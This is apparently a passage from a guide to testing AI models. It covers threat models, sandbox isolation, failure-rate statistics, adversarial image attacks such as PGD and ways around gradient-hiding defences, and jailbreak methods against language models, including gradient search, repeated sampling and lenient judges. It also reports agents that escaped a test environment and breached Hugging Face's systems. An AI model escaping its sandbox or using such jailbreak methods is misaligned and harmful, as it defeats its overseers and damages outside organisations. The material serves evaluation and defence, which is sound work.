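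More access is not always the most useful thing to ask for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own detection model in three tasks. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

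In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a small classifier treated two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detection model was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the auditor was estimating a difference between average outputs and could already see the outputs. In the second task, the auditor had to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries were allowed. Each further level of access to the model's internals generally helped.

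The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Seeing the activations of one internal layer raised the detectors' AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Detectors that saw one layer reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts, while those that saw none reached only 0.90 with 3,000. Detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and more data or access sometimes made this worse.

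The first two tasks used small classifiers with five input features, so their figures are weak evidence about large language models. The results still weaken any general rule that more access is better. Casper and colleagues are right that some questions can't be answered from outputs, but an auditor who wants to measure an average difference in outputs may do better to negotiate for more queries than for the weights.

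### Writing the threat model

A robustness or privacy test also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Without one, "the attack failed" could mean anything from one attempt by an amateur to a month of work by experts. For the insurance company's chatbot, two plausible attackers might look like this:

| | A customer in the chat window | Someone with a copy of the weights |
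|---|---|---|
| Wants | One adjuster's private number | Any personal data that the model memorised |
| Knows | The adjuster's name and some published attacks | The model's architecture and some likely training sources |
| Can access | Text that has passed the company's filters | Weights, gradients and output probabilities, with no filters |
| Can spend | 1,000 messages over a weekend | $5,000 of computing time over three months |

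The number of attempts is easy to leave out, but it often decides the result. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs one cent, an attacker will spend $10 on average to succeed. A tester who stops after 100 attempts has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the attack work, and might wrongly report that the model resists it. Testers should also specify how long each conversation can be. OWASP notes that a model that resists an attack in a single message may give way after ten or more.

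A tester with less time than the attacker can partly compensate with better access. Casper and colleagues note that gradient-based attacks find weaknesses more efficiently than trial and error, so they are worth running even on a model that customers will reach only through an API. Such a test is not unrealistically harsh, because an attacker without access to the weights can develop an attack on a similar public model and then try it on the real target.

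OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know the published attacks. It also recommends setting aside attacks whose success the organisation would tolerate, and reporting untested threats. The threat model should also define what counts as a successful attack before the test begins. For example, if the attacker wants a phone number, the tester has to decide whether nine correct digits out of ten count as a leak. It is too easy to choose a convenient answer after seeing the results.

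### Isolating the test

A model that can run programs or use the internet may do real damage during a test. The test should run in an environment with made-up passwords and accounts, logs that the model cannot alter, and no route to outside systems. The tester should check this isolation from inside the environment, for example by trying to reach an outside computer that the tester controls, because a network rule may be missing or badly configured. A person also needs a way to stop the test at once.

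In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations. Goyal and colleagues write that OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. California's SB 53, which requires developers to report certain serious incidents, did not apply because its definition covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Testing a model that has tools therefore carries the risk that isolation will fail, and testers need a plan for reporting such a failure even where no law requires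 it.

Isolation also means keeping trials separate from one another. If the model can save notes or files, those left from one trial may affect the next, so the tester should restore the environment to the same state before each trial. But very strict isolation can make the environment obviously artificial, which may help the model recognise that it is being tested.

### What zero failures can show

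Suppose a model produces no failures in 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. At any higher rate, 1,000 trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n*.

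If a product receives a million similar requests a day, a bound of 0.3 per cent would allow about 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require about three million trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the product will receive, which is almost never true of a hand-written test set.

When there are some failures, Miller recommends reporting a standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary between tests of the same size:

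SE = √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed failure rate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of it. For 50 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from 3.6 to 6.4 per cent. With no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails, so the 3/*n* bound is the right one to use.

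### Repeated attempts are often not independent

If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

But a success rate of 1 per cent is usually an average over many prompts. Every prompt might work 1 per cent of the time, or one prompt in 100 might always work and the others never. In the second case, an attacker who picks one prompt at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1 per cent chance of success, because every attempt gives the same result. Real prompts fall somewhere in between. Whenever success rates differ between prompts, the average chance of success in 100 attempts at a single prompt is below 63 per cent. An attacker who learns from each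 refusal and changes the prompt may do better.

The same problem affects how confident the tester can be. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts make 1,000 answers, but if the ten answers to a prompt tend to agree, the test provides little more information than 100 trials. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate could then be close to 3 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent.

Miller solves this by calculating clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results within a group agree. A group can be several questions about the same passage, or translations of the same question. On DROP, a reading test, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points, so the simple formula had made the result look about three times as precise as it was.

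He also calculates how much it helps to ask each question more than once. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. After a few answers per question, the budget is therefore better spent on new questions. To compare two models, the tester should give both the same questions and calculate the standard error from the difference between their scores on each question. This usually makes the comparison more precise without extra trials, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

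### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's mistakes can swamp a low failure rate. Suppose that a model truly fails 1 per cent of the time, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 2 per cent of good outputs. The reported rate will be

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288

or 2.88 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the flagged outputs are false alarms. They outnumber the real failures because there are 99 good outputs for every bad one. If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a simple correction recovers the true rate:

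true rate = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Here *q* is the reported rate, *s* is the share of failures that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

The correction is accurate only if the estimates of *s* and *f* are accurate. If the tester estimated *f* at 2.5 per cent, the corrected rate would be 0.43 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent, it would be 1.56 per cent. People would have to label about 3,000 good outputs to estimate *f* to within half a percentage point. When failures are rare, it usually takes less work to have people check every output that the judge flags. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge would flag about 288, and the checkers would confirm about 90 as failures. Dividing by the judge's catch rate of 0.90 gives 100 failures, or 1 per cent. The tester still needs a good estimate of the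 catch rate, which may be lower for unusual failures than for the examples used to measure it.

A judge that misses failures also weakens a clean result. If it catches 90 per cent of them, no flags in 1,000 independent trials puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.33 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a judge that catches them all.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

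A test of 1,000 prompts can't directly measure something that happens on one prompt in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such cases from prompts that have not yet produced the behaviour. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. If two prompts have produced only refusals so far, but one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion, the first is riskier.

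The method looks at how this probability rises among the riskiest prompts. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, the highest scores should often lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here ψ is the score that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of *n*. Along this line, every tenfold increase in *n* divides −ln *p* by the same factor.

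For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent. The values of −ln *p* are 6.91 and 4.61, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing 4.61 by 1.5 gives 3.07, which corresponds to a probability of 4.6 per cent for the riskiest prompt in 10,000. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.05, which corresponds to 12.9 per cent for the riskiest prompt in 100,000, far above the probability for any prompt in the test.

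Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using automatically generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

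The total risk across all prompts matters as well as the risk from the riskiest one. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk could be high even when each prompt was unlikely to produce a harmful answer.

The method takes the least computation when the tester can see output probabilities and so calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer without generating it. A tester who sees only the outputs has to run each prompt many times. A forecast based on ten prompts is also sensitive to which ten were sampled. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that the test and the deployment draw their prompts from the same distribution. That may be reasonable for ordinary customers if the developer has records of earlier use, but attackers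 change their prompts when the old ones fail.

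## Testing with perturbed and unfamiliar inputs

An attacker searches for inputs that make a model fail. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A tester can define the search precisely for a classifier because every test input has a correct class and the tester can measure how far an altered input is from the original. Most of the research uses images, so the examples here do too.

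### Robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model errs. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst change within a stated size limit, ε:

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ]

Here *f* is the model, *x*ᵢ is one of *n* test inputs, *y*ᵢ is its correct class and δ is the change. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so an input counts only if the model is right after every permitted change.

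Testers measure the size of a change, ‖δ‖, in different ways. The most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single number in the input. An image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm allows a large change to a few numbers or a small change to many.

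A robust accuracy figure means little without the size limit on the perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for one training method on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Robust accuracy was 23.78 per cent at a limit of 8/255, 10.93 per cent at 16/255 and 4.13 per cent at 32/255.

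Testers cannot try every permitted change to an image. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 17 values, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. Testers instead run an attack that searches for a harmful change. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust on that image. If it doesn't, either no such change exists or the search missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for the images tested, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

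### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test models and to train them. It holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss:

1. Start from a random point within the size limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each number in the input.
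3. Move each number by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number has moved beyond the limit, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, for the ℓ∞ norm:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α sgn(∇ₓL(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

The step size is α, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient, and Π is the projection.

Suppose an image has only two numbers, which change by *a* and *b*. The correct class leads the other by 12 − 2*a* + (*b* + 3)² points, and the model errs when this lead falls below zero. The loss rises as the lead falls. The limit is 8 and the step size is 2, as in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training, but the search starts from the original image to keep the numbers simple.

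Raising *a* always reduces the lead. Lowering *b* reduces it while *b* is above −3, and raising *b* reduces it below that point.

| Step | *a* | *b* | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | −3 |

After four steps the model errs. A fifth step would take *a* to 10, and the projection would set it back to 8.

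An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the maximum allowed size. Here it would set *a* = 8 and *b* = −8, where the lead is 12 − 16 + 25 = 21, the same as for the original image. A tester who ran only this attack would wrongly count the image as robust.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real model. They used adversarial training, which runs PGD on each training image and trains the model on the altered version. The resulting CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. With the same weights, its accuracy fell as the attack searched more, from 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack to 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under 20.

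They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and reached similar losses almost every time. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their method, since RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, later recorded 44.04 per cent accuracy for the paper's model under a stronger set of attacks.

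### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can stop PGD without making the model more robust. For example, a company might round every pixel value in an image to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the model. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Harmful changes may still exist, because a slightly larger change can push many values over a rounding boundary.

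*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide the gradient and a way around each.

| What the defence does | Effect on the gradient | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a step such as rounding | It is missing or wrong | Run the step normally, but compute the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced it |
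| Adds randomness | It reflects only one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Feeds outputs back through a network many times | It shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous | Rewrite the problem in other variables, so that the attack avoids the loop |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on hiding gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the seven fell to zero accuracy under attack when used without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept 47 per cent accuracy.

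Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. Nearly all did so by 2020, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

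One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that did not track errors, so even a perfect search could end on an image that the model classified correctly. Some defences try to detect altered images from their unusual activations. Tramèr and colleagues attacked these defences by altering the input until its activations at an inner layer matched those of a real photograph from another class.

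No single strategy worked against all 13, which is why Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack and the current records

A standard automatic test can expose many weak defences with little effort. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester can't weaken it by choosing a poor step size. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients.

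An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same, at least one attack succeeds on 50.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, generally exclude defences with zero gradients, randomness or an internal optimisation loop, since these often obstruct the attack without improving robustness. The best results on 22 May 2026 were:

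| Images | Size limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs | 4/255 (ℓ∞) | 59.68% | 78.62% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 94.78 per cent on unaltered images and 0.00 per cent under either attack, so adversarial training clearly works. But changes of at most 8 steps in 255 still make the best model misclassify about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise classify correctly.

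Progress on this benchmark has been slow. The best result at 8/255 was 65.87 per cent in late 2020. The current leader, still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), dates from 2024 and used 300 million additional synthetic images in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

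The second entry on the CIFAR-10 list shows why AutoAttack is only a minimum test. This model adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading model and scores 75.28 per cent on RobustBench under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack that used a smooth approximation of MeanSparse to compute gradients reduced this to 73.10 per cent, below the model without MeanSparse, so the apparent improvement came from a weakness in AutoAttack.

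### Certified robustness

A tester can try to prove that no harmful change exists within a certain distance of the input, instead of searching for one. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, does this by changing the model so that it classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class.

Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the top class wins on at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

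*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the top class from the others and the cloud moves straight towards it. If 90 per cent of the copies are on the top class's side, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the boundary. The top class keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary.

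The guarantee covers less than it may seem to:

- It applies to the smoothed classifier. A company that ships the same weights without the noise and the vote has no guarantee.
- It promises a stable answer, which may be stably wrong.
- It covers only changes up to the radius in the ℓ2 norm. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, well outside 0.64. A small rotation can be further away still.
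- The tester has to estimate *p* from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 1,000 copies all agree, the 95 per cent lower bound on *p* is about 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which tends to lower *p*. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 is heavy noise.

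The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that breaks certified defences. An attack can succeed even when the defence's proof is correct if it goes outside the proof's assumptions, for instance with a change that is larger than the certified radius but still looks natural.

### Natural corruptions and new populations

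When unfamiliar input involves no attacker, as with photographs taken through a dirty lens, testers need to know how often the model fails under conditions it will probably meet. Robust accuracy is a poor guide to this. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4 per cent of 1,000 images correctly under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models classified only 22.0 to 38.8 per cent correctly.

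Adversarial training raises the average score across the corruptions in the CIFAR-10-C test set, which include noise, blur and changes in brightness. The ordinary model scores 73.46 per cent on this set, and the best model on RobustBench scores 92.78 per cent. A model with a high average can still do badly under one condition, so the tester should also publish the score for each corruption and severity.

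A change in the mix of people can lower a model's overall accuracy even if the model does as well on each group as before. Suppose a model reads scans correctly for 96 per cent of adults and 70 per cent of children. If children make up 5 per cent of the test set, overall accuracy is 94.7 per cent. In a clinic where half the patients are children, it is 83 per cent. If the tester reports accuracy for each group separately, the clinic can calculate the figure for its own patients.

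This calculation fails if the relation between input and correct answer changes within a group. For example, the same shadow on a scan may usually mean one disease in one country and a different one elsewhere. Reweighting old results can't reveal such a change, so the tester needs new, correctly labelled examples from the new population.

### Combinations of changes

A model that finds lane markings despite fog or motion blur alone may fail when both occur together. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with each kind of change added. Three kinds, each with five levels of severity plus "none", give 6³ = 216 combinations, and four give 1,296.

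Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of most of these tests. Their study, *TestifAI*, was presented at the software engineering conference ICSE. If changes acted independently, multiplying the scores for each change would give the combined score. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three.

This shortcut counts the model's ordinary errors more than once, even when the changes don't interact. One of the study's models scored 82.2 per cent on unaltered images. If two changes didn't affect its accuracy, it would still score 82.2 per cent with both applied, but multiplying the scores would predict 67.6 per cent. Dividing each score by the accuracy on unaltered inputs before multiplying would correct this.

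Arif and colleagues' main method avoids the shortcut. It runs the 91 tests that involve at most two changes and uses the results to train a random forest, a simple statistical model built from many decision trees, to predict the results of the 125 tests with all three changes. The researchers checked the predictions by running every test on five tasks, including traffic signs, road scenes and pairs of questions with typing errors and synonyms.

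The error in aggregate robustness was below 7 per cent, and the method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer model runs, partly because each test stopped once its score had settled. The hardest check covered the 27 combinations in which all three changes had a severity of at least 3, none of which had been used to train the forest. In that check, the largest error in the average score across the five tasks was 0.109.

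This is accurate enough to show which regions deserve attention, but not to approve a safety-critical product, since an error of that size could turn a true score of 0.85 into a predicted 0.95. Testers should run the most important combinations even if their predicted scores are high.

### Average cases and corner cases

All these scores are averages over test inputs. Even robust accuracy, which takes the worst change to each image, weights every image equally. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that averaging hides the failures that matter most. A model with 99 per cent accuracy may have a severe fault in the remaining 1 per cent, and for a self-driving car, misclassifying a pedestrian is a much more serious error than misclassifying a can in the road.

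They recommend borrowing from software engineering, where testers deliberately write cases for unusual conditions and rank failures by severity. This helps because a random test set can miss rare situations. If a dangerous situation appears in one image in 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 images has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A tester who deliberately collects 300 such images and sees no failures can put the failure rate in that situation below about 1 per cent, provided the 300 are typical of it.

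Deliberate tests cover only the situations that someone thought of. Because the tester chose them, their failure rate doesn't show how often the product will fail overall. A random sample gives a better estimate of that. A report should present the two results separately, since merging them into one score would make both uninterpretable.

### Telling a sound robustness report from an unsound one

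Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a faulty attack. A reader can often check for them without access to the model.

| Result in the report | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| An attack that sees only outputs beats one that uses the weights | The second attacker knows more, so the gradient is probably misleading |
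| Random sampling finds harmful changes where a gradient-based attack finds none | The gradient-based search isn't working |
| A much larger size limit doesn't increase the attack's success | The larger limit includes every change that the smaller one allowed, and many more |
| An attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100 per cent of the time | With no limit, the attacker can replace the image entirely |

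Mądry and colleagues used similar reasoning to reject a published accuracy of 70 per cent at a limit of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any limit above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same grey, so no model can tell the classes apart.

Athalye and colleagues warn that this list may not catch every case, so the absence of these signs does not prove that the attack was strong. A sound report also states the size limit and how the tester measured it, gives the same model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and includes AutoAttack or an attack at least as strong. It then describes an attack designed for the particular defence, including the versions that failed, so readers can judge how hard the testers tried. For a certified result, the report should give the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the chance of a wrong certificate.

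The best evidence of robustness comes from outsiders who have tried to break the model and failed. They can only try if the developer releases the model or gives them access. Tramèr and colleagues could obtain the code for all 13 defences they attacked. They sent their results to the original researchers, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

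## Testing a language model with adversarial prompts

Testers of image models can limit how much an attacker changes each pixel, because a photograph still shows the same object when its pixel values change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Text has no comparable measure, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot can also send any text, without staying close to an original prompt.

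Testers replace the size limit and the correct class with a set of forbidden behaviours, an attack budget and a judge of the responses. The behaviours are things the model should refuse to do, such as writing an email that tricks people into giving away their passwords. The budget limits the number of prompts, responses or dollars that the tester spends on each behaviour. The usual result is the attack success rate, or ASR:

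ASR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[at least one of the first *K* responses to request *i* is a failure]

Here *n* is the number of forbidden requests and *K* is the budget. The ASR is a share of requests, not of responses. If a model answers each request harmfully once and refuses it 99 times, its ASR is 100 per cent with a budget of 100, even though only 1 per cent of its responses are harmful.

### A test from start to finish

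Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will help with fraud.

1. The tester writes 100 forbidden requests, each specific enough for a judge to distinguish real help from a vague answer, and removes near-duplicates.
2. For each one, the tester writes a harmless request on the same subject. The partner of a request for a fraudulent email might ask for a notice that teaches staff to recognise such emails.
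3. The tester sends all 200 requests in plain wording, with the same settings and number of attempts that the attacks will get.
4. The tester runs the attacks on the forbidden requests and saves every response.
5. The tester sends the harmless requests in the attacks' wording.
6. The judge scores all the responses, and people check a sample of its decisions.

An attack that makes many attempts may owe some of its success to repetition alone. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. The model refused them all when asked once. When the researchers repeated each request 100 times in the same words, their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42 per cent. An attack that uses 100 attempts should therefore be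 credited for its wording only if it succeeds on more requests than 100 plain attempts do.

The harmless requests show whether a model refuses too often, which the forbidden requests can't show because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on them. Suppose that under attack, model A complies with 10 of the 100 forbidden requests and refuses 3 of the 100 harmless ones, while model B complies with 2 and refuses 40. A report that gave only the ASR would rank B first, although a bank's training department could hardly use B.

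Sending the harmless requests in the attacks' wording tests whether the model can still interpret them. If the model answers a harmless request in plain wording but not in an attack's wording, the attack may simply have confused it. A low attack success rate (ASR) would then be weak evidence that the model recognises forbidden content.

Some requests don't clearly belong on either list. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, had two specialists review each of 180 technical requests. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where a harmful procedure can also have an industrial use. A tester should report such requests separately, because refusing them may be correct or excessive.

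### How attackers search

Gradient-guided search uses the model's weights to find adversarial prompts. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023. The attacker adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request to make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The gradient suggests which tokens to replace, and the attacker tests many replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Tokens can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the gradient is only a rough guide. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. The paper describes gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable.

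Zou and colleagues also showed that strings developed on open models sometimes worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT. This is called transfer. Attacks can also transfer from one version of a model to the next. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Repeated sampling needs no access to the weights. The attacker sends many randomly varied copies of a request and waits for one to work. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues reported an ASR of 89 per cent on GPT-4o with 10,000 samples per request. They found that the ASR rose with the number of samples *N* roughly as

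−ln(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. As in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, each tenfold increase divides the logarithm by a fixed factor. If the ASR is 20 per cent after 100 samples and 50 per cent after 1,000, the curve predicts 74 per cent after 10,000 and 88 per cent after 100,000. The rise is gradual because the easy requests fall first and the difficult ones remain. The curve lets a tester estimate the effect of a larger budget, but an extrapolation over several factors of ten may be far off.

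A second language model can also run the search. It proposes a prompt, receives the target's response and a score, and revises the prompt. Some versions keep a population of prompts and change the most successful ones, and others train the attacking model by rewarding it for successes. If the same judge guides the search and scores the final result, the attacking model may find prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that they used one model for both purposes in two of their eight attacks.

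Human testers can use tricks that automated tools have not been set up to try. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A typical person may not do better than the program, however, because the comparison was between hundreds of people and one program.

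### How lenient judges inflated success rates

Many early studies counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock phrase of refusal, such as "I'm sorry". This treats nonsense as a success. Two projects from 2024 tried to improve matters. HarmBench gave researchers a common set of forbidden behaviours and an automatic classifier to judge the responses. StrongREJECT dealt with what its title called "empty jailbreaks", in which the model does not refuse but gives no useful help. It scores a response as

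*z* = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2)/8

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. A specific and fairly convincing answer, with *s* = 5 and *c* = 4, scores 0.875. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on attacks against three small open models. The first judge searched for refusal phrases, the second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four of the attacks.

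| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Search by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Gradient-guided search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers looked at 50 of the translated responses from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had treated the prompt as a translation exercise and merely translated the request back into English. For persuasive rewording, the classifier was much stricter than the StrongREJECT judge, so no single correction factor can convert one judge's results into another's. The study had no independent human labels, so the table shows how much the judges disagree but not which is most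 accurate.

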